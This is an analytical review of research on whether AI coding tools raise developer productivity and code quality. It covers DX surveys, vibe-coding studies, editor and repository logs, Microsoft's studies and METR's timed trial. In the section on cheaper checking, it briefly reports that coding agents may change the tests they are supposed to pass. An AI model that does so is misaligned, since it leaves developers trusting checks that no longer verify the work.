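This comparison is between levels, but whether speed and perceived quality rise together depends on how they change. Within technology companies, throughput rose by about 40% in a year while perceived quality stayed within about a point. The gap between technology companies and traditional industries already existed in the first of the four quarters, so it may predate the tools. Banks answer to regulators and test heavily, which would make them slow and careful with or without AI. People also judge quality by local standards, and a developer at a software company may expect more of her code than one at a retailer does.

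Reock acknowledges that the pattern doesn't prove AI is lowering quality in the faster industries. The data compare measured throughput with perceived quality, so they can't show whether the developers who feel fastest also rate their software highest.

DX's measured quality data are harder to interpret. The main measure is the change failure rate, the share of releases that fail, for which DX uses an industry benchmark of 4%. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026) warned that some teams faced "a 50% increase in defects". According to the second-quarter report, this figure comes from some companies' failure rates rising by nearly two percentage points, about half of the 4% benchmark. The 50% therefore describes an increase in failed releases rather than in defects. In the latest quarter, the changes reached three points in both directions, so some companies improved by as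 much as others got worse. Reock notes that failure rates also varied before AI, though less widely.

A rising failure rate does more damage when a company also releases more often. Suppose a company makes 100 releases a quarter and 4 fail. If it moves to 160 releases and the failure rate rises to 6%, about 10 fail. A developer may not notice the small added risk per release in her own work, but customers encounter more than twice as many failures.

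DX has a commercial interest in the report's findings. Most parts of the report end by directing customers to the matching page of its product, and a finding that speed alone is misleading helps sell a product that also measures quality. DX's customers are companies that already pay to measure developers' work. The number of companies in its reports grew from over 400 to over 500 in one quarter, so some of the change over time may come from newly added companies.

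### How pooling companies can reverse the link

Even if companies with higher perceived productivity always had lower perceived code quality, we would not know whether the two rise together among developers within each company. In an invented example, three developers work at a software start-up and three at a bank. Each reports the hours she saves per week and answers two questions about the quality of her code, which are averaged into a score from 1 to 5.

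| Company | Developer | Hours saved | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Farah | 4 | 2 |
| Start-up | Greta | 5 | 2.5 |
| Start-up | Hana | 6 | 3 |
| Bank | Ines | 1 | 3.5 |
| Bank | Julia | 2 | 4 |
| Bank | Kim | 3 | 4.5 |

Within both the start-up and the bank, developers who save more time also rate their code higher, so Spearman's rho is +1 in each company. When all six developers are ranked together, the three who save the most time are the three who rate their code lowest. Each person's two ranks differ by 3, so the squared differences add up to 54 and rho is 1 − (6 × 54) / (6 × 35), or −0.54.

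The reversal arises because the difference between the two companies outweighs the differences among colleagues within them. The calculation multiplies each person's deviation from the average number of hours by her deviation from the average rating, then adds up the results. A positive total means that more hours tend to go with higher ratings. The total for the six people is −4.75. Differences among colleagues in the same company contribute +2, and the difference between the companies contributes −6.75, because the start-up averages 5 hours and a rating of 2.5 while the bank averages 2 hours and a rating of 4.

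The example does not show that saving time harms code, because the bank may have better testing and stricter rules on AI. It is just as possible that the fastest developers within each company rate their code lowest, while well-run companies score high on both speed and quality. Surveys such as DORA's pool people from many employers, so correlations computed from them mix differences within companies with differences between companies.

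The remedy is to subtract each company's average from its developers' answers before comparing them, which gives +1 in the example. Cheng and colleagues did something similar when they looked only at changes, which removed each Google engineer's lasting traits. DX could do this with its own data, since it collects hours saved and quality ratings from developers whose employers it knows. Reock lists averaging data by company among the report's limitations because it hides differences between teams in the same organisation.

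## Checking AI-written code: where speed and quality may conflict

In DX's data, engineers merged more work but became less confident that a change wouldn't break something. DORA found that AI adoption was associated with less stable releases. Less checking could explain both findings. A developer who skips some checks saves more time but lets more faults through, and discovers them later or not at all.

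Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, describes the same mechanism in terms of incentives. Speed and a sense of flow encourage people to accept code because it appears to work, even though it may be incorrect. If he is right, some of the time developers say they save comes from reading and testing less.

### How much developers check

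Sonar sells automated code-checking tools, so it gains from worries about AI-written code. In its 2026 survey of over 1,100 professional developers, 96% did not fully trust AI code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded history). So at least 48% neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it. The effort of review may be one reason, since 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

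Agents make checking harder because they write so much code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. To check the output, 63% compared it with the requirements, 56% looked through the changes, 38% relied on automated tests and 21% relied on another developer. About half (51%) found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

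Scientists who program seem to check AI-written code mostly by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) draws on 527 written answers, each about one task the respondent had done with AI. Over half mentioned running the code, but few mentioned automated tests or review by another person. Code for a statistical analysis can run successfully and still give a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

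### Practitioners' accounts of vibe coding

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in February 2025 for describing a program in ordinary language and accepting the AI's code after reading little or none of it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) draws on 518 accounts of what people did and thought, taken from 101 blog posts, forum threads and articles about vibe coding.

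| Subject | Accounts | Most common themes |
|---|---|---|
| Why people do it | 140 | Speed 62%, being able to build software at all 14% |
| What it is like | 132 | Instant success and flow 64%, repeated prompting 13% |
| Quality of the code | 114 | "Fast but flawed" 68%, fragile 19%, clean 3% |
| Checking | 132 | Skipped 36%, manual testing or edits 29%, trusted without checking 18%, left to the AI 10% |

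The accounts describe fast results and low trust in the code. Fawzy and colleagues conclude that vibe coders knowingly accept flawed code in exchange for speed. In a survey, these people would report higher productivity and lower quality, unlike most of DORA's respondents.

The percentages count accounts, not people, and one article can supply several. The accounts of speed and those of quality are also separate sets, so they don't show how often the two were reported together. A bigger limitation is that the researchers looked for people who did little testing or code review, and left out accounts of experienced developers who oversaw the work critically and didn't skip checks. The review therefore describes how people who wrote about unchecked code thought it turned out. It can't show how common skipping checks is, or whether the same people would have been as fast with proper checks.

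In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed a wider set of 266 sources published up to September 2026, 76 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the sources they could compare reported short-term gains in productivity and long-term harm to maintainability. The researchers rated the evidence for both findings as weak because some sources reported the opposite. Of the 109 sources that discussed productivity, 22 only asserted an effect.

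### Reading every line: developers in Bangladesh

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, asked more directly whether careful readers miss fewer faults. They surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who use AI coding assistants, mostly software engineers. They also watched 14 separately recruited developers each build a small web application with their own tools for 45 to 60 minutes.

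A quarter of the survey respondents said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. To check that the code worked, 73.3% ran it and looked at the output, while 26.7% used unit tests, which are automated tests of small parts of a program.

All but one of the 116 (99.1%) had at some time accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug. That figure says little by itself, because few programmers could claim never to have accepted a faulty change from a colleague. The correlations with careful reading are more informative:

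| Survey answer | Spearman's rho with careful reading |
|---|---|
| Accepts code because it "looks right" | -0.68 |
| Inspects less when the AI sounds confident | -0.62 |
| How often accepted code later showed a bug | -0.53 |
| Feels less ownership of the code | -0.46 |

All of these answers came from one questionnaire, so common method bias could have inflated the four correlations, though each is at least twice the 0.23 estimated earlier for unrelated attitudes. Some of the questions also overlap, most clearly in the first row, since accepting code because it looks right means not reading it carefully.

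The third row relates a habit to events, so it is better evidence for the trade-off. The true relationship could be stronger than -0.53, because light readers may never discover some of their bugs, or weaker, because people who think of themselves as careful may remember fewer of their mistakes. Latif and colleagues also suggest that general conscientiousness, rather than reading in particular, could account for part of the relationship.

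Developers who had programmed for at least eight years were much more likely to read every line of AI-written code, and made up 21 of the 29 who did. Only 10% to 13% of developers in each group with up to seven years' experience read every line, compared with 50% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53% of those with more.

The questionnaire used by Latif and colleagues had a section on perceived productivity and code quality, but they don't report whether the two are correlated. The correlations they report cover prompting, verification and experience. The study supports a link between reading AI-written code less closely and having more bugs, but it doesn't show whether people who read less closely also feel faster or think better of their code.

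### What the sessions added

The survey was anonymous and the 14 observed developers were a separate group, so the researchers could compare the two groups but not any one person's answers with that person's own behaviour. The two groups agreed fairly well on verification. Some of the 14 read every generated file before running anything, while others judged the application by what appeared on the screen and never read the source. One developer who never read the source stopped the agent when he saw its reasoning go wrong, but couldn't find a small bug in the finished code.

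The survey and the sessions differed most clearly on experience. In the survey, more experienced developers tended to read the code more carefully. In the sessions, the researchers asked participants to explain, fix or change part of what they had just built. Their speed depended on whether they had written or deliberately read that part, not on seniority. Three could not find the relevant code. Two others had typed almost nothing but were quick because their teams' shared instruction files had made the AI use a structure they already knew.

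Another reason for skipping checks, which the survey had not covered, came up in the sessions. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and one participant accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for it. He planned to fix any bugs later.

The missed faults were ones that a quick demonstration doesn't reveal, such as outdated packages, or a server and a web page whose data formats no longer matched. One survey respondent described a fix that silently turned off checks on users' input. Another merged a change after only skimming it, persuaded by the AI's confident tone and tidy summary of the cases it claimed to handle.

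Latif and colleagues conclude that verification took up most of the time AI had saved. But nobody in the study built the application without AI, so the study has no measured time saving to compare with the verification time.

### Similar opinions of the code, different checking

In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) followed their review with a survey of 162 vibe coders recruited through the paid research site Prolific. The respondents were split equally among people with no programming training, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it had no programming training.

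The three groups gave similar answers to all six questions about quality. The typical respondent in each group agreed that vibe-coded programs are useful for prototypes but often flawed, and also that AI code is sometimes clean and well structured. Saving time was an equally strong motive in all three groups.

In the survey, people who check AI code more did not seem to view it differently from those who check it less. This suggests that opinions of AI code come from something other than checking it, perhaps from what everybody has read about AI. But the questions were about AI code in general, not the respondent's own. With 54 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger differences. Fawzy and colleagues compared groups and did not correlate perceived speed with perceived quality.

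After accounting for how much people used the tools and how much they programmed without them, being a professional no longer made a detectable difference to how often they checked AI-written code. Each step up the scale of hours spent programming without AI was associated with about 15% higher odds of more frequent checking. If checking is a skill that people keep up by writing code themselves, it may decline as they write less.

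Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Relief*, asked 44 practitioners in nine organisations how AI affected productivity and software quality. Thirty-two reported a moderately or very positive effect on productivity, and 18 reported the same for quality. Between 6 and 18 people must therefore have reported both, and at least 14 saw a clear gain in productivity without a clear gain in quality. Four respondents could not judge the effect on quality, compared with one for productivity. Many described extra work supplying context and reviewing and correcting output, and one wrote that repeated reviewing and prompting could take more effort than traditional development.

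*How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish survey that received 163 responses between December 2025 and February 2026. Respondents reported how they validate AI code, how far they trust it and how it has affected their work, so their answers could show whether people who validate less report larger gains. In an open question, 79 people also described what helps them stay productive while managing risks to code quality. So far the researchers have published only the survey's design and the make-up of its sample, as the basis for a series of interviews, and are leaving the results for a separate publication.

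Their definition of validation may affect those results. It covers any behaviour meant to increase a user's confidence that the code does what she intended, so both running a program once and reading it closely for an hour would count.

### A worked example

The time lost to light checking depends on how often the code is faulty and how long a missed fault takes to repair. Suppose, with invented figures, that Dana and Emil from the earlier example use AI for tasks that take 60 minutes by hand. Prompting takes 10 minutes, the AI's code has one fault per task on average, and each fault they miss takes 120 minutes to repair later. Dana checks for 35 minutes and misses 5% of faults. Emil checks for 5 minutes and misses 40%.

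| Minutes per task | Dana (careful) | Emil (light) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 35 | 5 |
| Total on the day | 45 | 15 |
| Saving compared with 60 minutes by hand | 15 | 45 |
| Average later repair | 5% × 120 = 6 | 40% × 120 = 48 |
| Net saving | 9 | -3 |

Emil feels that he saves three times as much as Dana, but once the repairs are done he has lost 3 minutes per task and she has gained 9. The result depends on the assumptions. With f faults per task,

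Dana's net saving = 15 − 6f

Emil's net saving = 45 − 48f

Emil comes out ahead if f is below 30/42, or about 0.7. The example also assumes that hand-written code needs no later repairs. If such repairs averaged 10 minutes per task, Dana's net saving would rise to 19 minutes and Emil's to 7. Light checking would then save time compared with writing by hand, but still less than careful checking.

Now suppose a survey asks Dana and Emil about speed and quality. Over 100 tasks, Dana finds 95 faults before release and Emil finds 60. Because she has seen more of the AI's mistakes, she may well rate its code lower than he does. Emil then reports both the larger time saving and the better code, so the speed and quality ratings correlate positively, even though 40 faults remain in his work and only 5 in hers.

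Emil could be sincere, just as developers can believe that insecure code is safe. The faults he missed may not surface for months, and when they do, he may record the repair as ordinary bug fixing and not as time lost because of AI. If a colleague does the repair instead, Emil keeps his 45 minutes but the colleague loses 48, and that loss will not appear in Emil's answers about his own time.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how much engineers spend on AI, gives evidence that AI use does take up some of colleagues' time. Of 299 people who answered, 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. The survey's question about hours saved leaves this time out because it covers only the time that the respondent's own tool saved or lost them. The 1.6-hour figure depends on respondents guessing correctly which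 material came from AI.

Fixing AI-written code may take longer if nobody understands it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when those people had to extend the program without the agent.

### Cheaper checking and low-risk code

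Developers can sometimes avoid this trade-off, because reading every line is only one way to check code. If automated tests let Dana check in 15 minutes instead of 35 and still miss only 5% of faults, her net saving rises from 9 minutes to 29. She would then be faster than before, with code that is just as good. Alenezi recommends going further by writing precise specifications first and letting automated checks reject any code that doesn't meet them. He bases this on published studies rather than a new experiment, and he accepts that for simple projects the specifications can take more work than they save.

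Experienced developers already seem to work partly this way. According to research cited in the same case study of AI-written software, they control agents by prompting, approving plans and validating results. The instruction files in Bangladesh served a similar purpose for the two participants who could navigate code they had typed little of themselves.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that unit tests scale poorly in real use and may not suit the task or the user's expertise. Agents may also change the tests they are supposed to pass. The paper recommends that agents present their work in forms people can judge quickly, such as a web page instead of its code. Some organisations now use AI to review code, according to *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,713 AI review comments. This reduces the work of checking, but an AI reviewer built on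 the model that wrote the code may miss that model's mistakes.

Better models produce fewer faults. If the AI's code has one fault in every two tasks instead of one in each, Dana's net saving is 12 minutes and Emil's is 21, so Emil's light checking becomes the better choice. But if the remaining faults are harder to see, Emil will miss more than 40% of them. If he misses 90%, his net saving falls back to −9 minutes, even with half as many faults. Quality also depends on the tool, not only the year. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents on real projects and found that, on several measures, quality differed more between agents than between agents and people.

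Some code also needs less checking because its faults do little harm. If a missed fault loses 20 minutes, as it might in a script that one person uses once, Dana saves 14 minutes and Emil 37. With one fault per task, careful checking is worthwhile only when a missed fault loses more than about 86 minutes. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said that they review production code strictly and are more lenient with internal or experimental work. Participants in Bangladesh kept work such as logins and database design for themselves because mistakes there have serious consequences. Focusing limited attention on the riskier code is sensible, as long as experimental code is reviewed again before it goes into production.

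## Developers' answers set beside their activity logs

A developer who checks AI-written code lightly may misjudge both the time she saved and the quality of the code, so researchers also look at activity logs. According to *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, studies that ask developers about productivity give more positive results than studies that measure it. But logs can mislead too, depending on what they record and whose work they cover.

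### JetBrains: 62 answers and 800 devices

JetBrains sells code editors and an AI assistant that runs inside them. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, most of them JetBrains employees, compared survey answers with two years of records from the company's editors. They invited 1,231 people who had earlier told JetBrains that they used AI tools. Of the 67 who finished the survey, five had not used AI for coding, which left 62.

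The editor records came from other people. The researchers chose 400 devices whose owners used the JetBrains assistant at least once a month from April to October 2024, and 400 whose owners never used it. They estimated how each group's activity changed per month from October 2022 to September 2024.

| Survey question | Answers (62 people) | What the logs counted | AI users, change per month | Non-users, change per month |
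|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82.3% higher, 3.2% lower | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48.4% higher, 9.7% lower | Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 |
| Editing one's own code | 43.5% more often, 6.5% less | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Switching between tasks | 25.8% more often, 21% less | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

Of the 62 respondents, 51 felt more productive and 30 thought their code had improved. So between 19 and 30 of them (31% to 48%) must have reported both gains, and at least 21 felt more productive but did not think their code had improved. Sergeyuk and colleagues report the two answers separately, but they have published the anonymised responses, so anyone could count the exact overlap.

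The typing records are consistent with the productivity answers. By the end of the two years, AI users were typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, or roughly 640 more per working day. For non-users the rise was about 1,700 a month. But typing is an odd measure of an AI tool's help, because a developer who accepts a whole function from the assistant has typed none of it, and 56.5% of respondents said they now spent less time coding. Extra typing can also be rework. For every 100 extra characters, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and non-users about 10.

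The researchers' choice of devices may also have exaggerated the difference. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, or they could not have used the assistant. Non-users only had to be active in October 2022 and October 2024, and the researchers counted any idle month in between as zero. Choosing people who are certain to be active in the final months pushes their trend upwards even if the assistant has no effect. The trend line also starts a month before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether typing sped up when people adopted the assistant.

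Some "non-users" probably used AI. Among the survey respondents, 42 used ChatGPT and 29 used Copilot, compared with 23 who used the JetBrains assistant. A developer who used ChatGPT in a browser but never tried the JetBrains assistant would count as a non-user in the logs.

Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes how developers work in ways they don't always notice. The switching figures fit this, but the change is small. The monthly number of returns to the editor rose by 6.4 each month, which adds up to about 147 more a month after two years, or seven more per working day. It isn't surprising that 53.2% of respondents noticed no change, especially since the survey asked about switching between tasks or trains of thought rather than between windows.

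### Debugging as a stand-in for quality

The logs recorded how often developers started the debugger, a tool for stepping through a program to find faults. Sergeyuk and colleagues chose this measure because more debugging may mean more faults or more uncertainty. If debugging does reflect code quality, AI users' code stayed about as good as before while non-users' code improved, which would be hard to reconcile with the reports of the 48.4% who said AI had improved their code.

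But the number of debugging sessions depends on more than the number of faults:

sessions = faults in the code × share the developer notices × share of those she investigates with the debugger

Suppose a developer's code has 20 faults a month. She notices 80% of them and uses the debugger for half of those, so she starts 8 debugging sessions and overlooks 4 faults. With AI she produces more code, with 32 faults a month, and reads it less closely, so she notices only 50%. Her log still shows 8 debugging sessions, but she now overlooks 16 faults.

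A steady number of debugging sessions could also mean fewer faults per line, since AI users typed more. Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that AI users may catch errors earlier, before they need the debugger. One developer they interviewed said he triple-checked AI code and still felt uneasy, and a developer like him might start more sessions out of caution. Others paste the error message into a chat tool and never open the debugger.

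Developers who say their code has improved may therefore be right or wrong, and the debugging records can't settle it.

### Active developers take up the tools first

NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public agency, gave GitHub Copilot to 100 volunteers in September 2023. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) draws on work from 703 of the division's public repositories (stored projects with their full history) in the year before and the year after that date. Despite the number of repositories, the study covers only 39 developers, of whom 25 used Copilot and 14 did not.

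| Lines of code per developer per week | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Added by Copilot users | 188 | 200 |
| Added by non-users | 80 | about 70 |
| Removed by Copilot users | 105 | about 98 |
| Removed by non-users | 40 | about 30 |

Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant change in Copilot users' activity after the tool arrived. In the second year, users added 130 more lines a week than non-users, but they had already been adding 108 more before anybody had Copilot. The gap grew by 22 lines a week, which estimates Copilot's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

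This is a selection problem because people who choose a tool differ from people who don't in some ways that also affect the outcome. The volunteers at NAV IT may have had jobs that involved more coding, or liked new tools. One developer saw no need for Copilot because his team had already designed away most of its repetitive code. Selection also affects surveys of AI users, because people who write a lot of code have more time to save.

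Stray and colleagues also compared each developer's answer with that developer's own activity log, which few studies can do. In March and April 2024, the 25 Copilot users rated how their productivity had changed since they got the tool. None reported a decrease, although many were committing less code than before. The ratings showed little correlation with changes in weekly commits (Spearman's rho = 0.17, p = 0.41) or net lines of code (rho = 0.09).

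These correlations are weak and, with only 25 people, imprecise. By a standard approximation, the true rho for commits could be from about −0.25 to +0.55, so the data are consistent with no link or a moderate one. The ratings and logs also cover different periods, since people gave their ratings about six months after Copilot arrived and the log comparison covers a full year. Developers also described benefits that commits don't measure. One said he now rarely spent a whole day stuck on a problem.

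The evidence on quality is thinner. Measures of the code's structure, such as how complicated its functions were, hardly changed. This matches the developers' opinions, since none of the 13 interviewed in late 2023 thought Copilot had made their code worse. But the interviewees worried about hidden mistakes and subtle bugs, which these measures can miss because a short, simple function can still be wrong.

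Researchers can avoid self-selection by studying everyone who gained access to a tool, whether or not they used it. In *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?*, Sesari, Mogos and colleagues (2026) applied similar activity measures to 199 GitHub users whose profiles mention a disability. They found no broad rise or fall in activity between the periods before and after December 2024, when GitHub made Copilot free to everyone. But public records don't reliably show who used AI, so the comparison mixes people who used it with people who didn't, which would dilute any effect.

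### Comparing engineers with themselves

Microsoft's researchers have much more data on selection. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI tools, as the researchers acknowledge in the newer of the two studies described here. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers as the company introduced coding agents that work from the command line, a text window for typing instructions to the computer. Engineers who had been opening two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's agent than engineers who had opened none. Among those who tried it, the more active group also had 31% higher odds of continuing to use it during the first two weeks. The selection that Stray and colleagues saw among 39 people therefore also appears at this scale, though less strongly.

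The usual remedy for differences between engineers is to compare each engineer only with herself, as Cheng and colleagues did at Google. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, made the same comparison for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They also held constant the time each engineer spent in code editors and web browsers, because engineers both use Copilot more and produce more pull requests in busy weeks.

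| Copilot use in the week | Pull requests compared with the same engineer's weeks without Copilot |
|---|---|
| Low (1 to 41 interactions) | 21% more |
| Moderate (42 to 164) | 39% more |
| High (165 or more) | 41% more |

Heilman and colleagues looked for other explanations. If team-wide deadlines caused the result, an engineer's Copilot use should also predict her teammates' pull requests, but those rose by only 1% to 2%. The increase was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The remaining alternative explanation is that an engineer may use Copilot more in weeks when the task suits it.

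Murphy-Hill and colleagues used the output of engineers who never adopted command-line agents to predict how many pull requests adopters would have merged without them. Adopters merged about 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived in October 2025, three months early, they found almost no difference (−1.1%), which suggests that the two groups' output was not already diverging.

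These effects are larger than the one at NAV IT, possibly because the tools are newer, Microsoft counted pull requests instead of commits, and 25 people are too few to detect a modest gain reliably. The Microsoft studies support developers who say they get more done, but did not test whether the code is better. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed costs such as added complexity.

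### The productivity-experience paradox

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed the same engineers twice, six months apart, in late 2024 and early 2025, but used no logs. The first round had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101. Ninety-five people took part in both, so 40% of the first group dropped out.

In each round, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. Of the 95 who answered both times, 77% gave the same rating, and nobody moved to a negative one. But the share who said AI had worsened at least one of three parts of their working experience (mental effort, the speed of feedback on their work, or their ability to stay in the flow) rose from 14% to 27%. Speed of feedback improved, while the other two declined by amounts that could be due to chance. Vella and Blincoe call this combination the productivity-experience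 paradox. One engineer wrote, "This does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process".

The dropout matters because engineers who lose patience with AI may also stop answering surveys about it. People who stayed and people who left were similar in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size and country, but the study did not compare how productive they had felt in the first round. If 84% of the 95 who stayed but only 60% of the 63 who left would have reported a gain, the overall share would be about 75%. The study also excluded anyone who had given up AI altogether, and Vella and Blincoe say the figure should be read as 84% of continuing users.

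The results are some evidence against a strong halo effect. The answers in GitHub's first Copilot survey agreed closely with one another, but in this study the three ratings of experience had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.24 to 0.56. General attitude still played some part, since engineers who would be more disappointed to lose the tools also rated their productivity higher (rho 0.48).

The study also found different patterns when comparing engineers with each other and when following the same engineers over time. In the first round, engineers who reported better flow also reported higher productivity (rho 0.49), and the link was weaker in the second round (0.20). Engineers whose flow rating changed between rounds did not tend to change their productivity rating in the same direction. This is weak evidence that the two ratings are unrelated within a person, because so few productivity ratings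 changed.

Vella and Blincoe also asked engineers how much time they spent on six tasks when using AI, on a scale from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning about the same. They averaged the ratings separately for the three tasks that create code and the three that check it.

| Average rating (88 people) | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Creating (designing, writing and restructuring code) | 2.51 | 2.40 |
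| Checking (reviewing, testing and debugging) | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| Checking minus creating | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The shift in balance towards verification was statistically significant. However, the second-round average for checking was still just below 3, so these engineers reported spending about the same time on checking as before AI, and much less on writing. If the tools also lead them to produce more code, they have to check more of it in the same time. Vella and Blincoe think some checking goes unreported, because an engineer who reads a suggestion before accepting it may not think of that as reviewing.

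The survey had no question about whether AI had made code better or worse, so it can't show how many engineers perceived gains in both productivity and quality. Participants only ranked seven concerns about the tools, and an engineer can rank quality as her main concern and still believe that her own code has improved. Quality came first for 44% in the first round and 36% in the second, while maintainability rose from 3% to 19%.

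### Which perceptions a log can test

A log can fairly test a developer's answer only if both cover the same thing, the same person and the same period. Most of the logs in these studies are better for checking claims about speed or habits than claims about quality.

| Log | Perception it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and deletions in the editor | "I write less code by hand" | Code the AI inserts, and work in a browser or terminal |
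| Debugging sessions | "I spend less time debugging" | Faults nobody noticed, and errors pasted into a chat |
| Commits and lines of code | "I produce more code" | Discarded drafts, design, and help given to colleagues |
| Merged pull requests | "I finish more changes" | Abandoned changes, and whether the finished ones were useful |
| Complexity of functions | "My code is simpler" | Bugs and security holes |

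A log that leaves out discarded drafts can make a developer's work look better or worse than it was. Suppose Dana asks an agent for three versions of a web page, compares them for half an hour and commits the best. The commit log omits the half-hour, so the work looks faster than it was. It also omits the two rejected versions, which may be why the page is good. Microsoft's count similarly includes only pull requests merged within 28 days, so it omits abandoned ones even when somebody spent time reviewing them.

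When agents work in parallel with a developer, time in the editor no longer reflects the amount of work under way. A senior developer at Microsoft told Murphy-Hill and colleagues that a coding task often took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, with 10 to 15 minutes for each round. During those 50 to 150 minutes, the developer reviewed other people's code or sat in meetings. An editor log would show little activity that morning, even though the pull-request log would include a finished change. Holding editor time constant, as Heilman and colleagues did for Copilot inside the editor, would therefore not make a fair comparison for these agents.

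Developers have the same trouble when they estimate their own savings. If Dana runs three agents for two hours on tasks that would each have taken her two hours by hand, she may say she saved four hours. But several Microsoft developers said that agents let them take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as splitting up a huge test project. If Dana would have skipped two of her three tasks without agents, she saved no time, although she completed two extra tasks.

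## Perceived speed against timed work: the METR trial

Developers usually know roughly how long a task took. To estimate how much time AI saved, they also have to guess how long the task would have taken without it, and activity logs rarely let anyone check that guess. A randomised trial can check it because it randomly assigns the tasks on which a developer may use AI.

METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do, ran a trial from February to June 2025 that timed experienced open-source developers with and without access to AI tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut their time by about 20%. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, not today's agents, but the gap between belief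 and measurement is still useful evidence on how well people judge their own speed.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing reported bugs, split into tasks of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it.

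METR assigned 136 tasks to allow AI and 110 to prohibit it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers recorded how many minutes they spent on each task before and after another contributor reviewed it. METR paid them $150 an hour.

By chance, the AI tasks were slightly harder. Developers had forecast that they would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues allowed for this with a regression:

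log(time) = α + β × (AI allowed) + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + ε

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and the forecast is a proxy for difficulty. The effect of AI on time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase means β is about 0.17. The 95% interval for the increase is 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the various estimates come out like this:

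| Whose estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast (34 people) | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast (54 people) | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the work | 80 |
| Timed result | 119 |

### Right about the tasks, wrong about the tool

The timed result also relies on the developers, who recorded how long each task took. Screen recordings support their records. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by video length and 24% by the developers' records. The developers therefore knew how long each task had taken but still misjudged how AI had affected their total time. That effect is hard to judge from memory, because each developer did about 15 tasks of varying difficulty and did each one only once.

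The developers forecast individual task times fairly well. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they forecast a saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. They ranked the tasks roughly correctly but overstated the overall benefit by about 40 percentage points. Spearman's rho between perceived and actual speed could therefore be high in a group where nearly everyone is too optimistic.

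Developers may have overestimated their speed partly because working with AI felt easier. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle, which may have made the time seem shorter. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that people would do so only because they had misjudged their speed.

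Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain why AI slowed the developers down, and found some evidence for five. The developers' optimism may have led them to use AI where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needed to know wasn't written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an attempt with AI before discarding it and writing the code himself.

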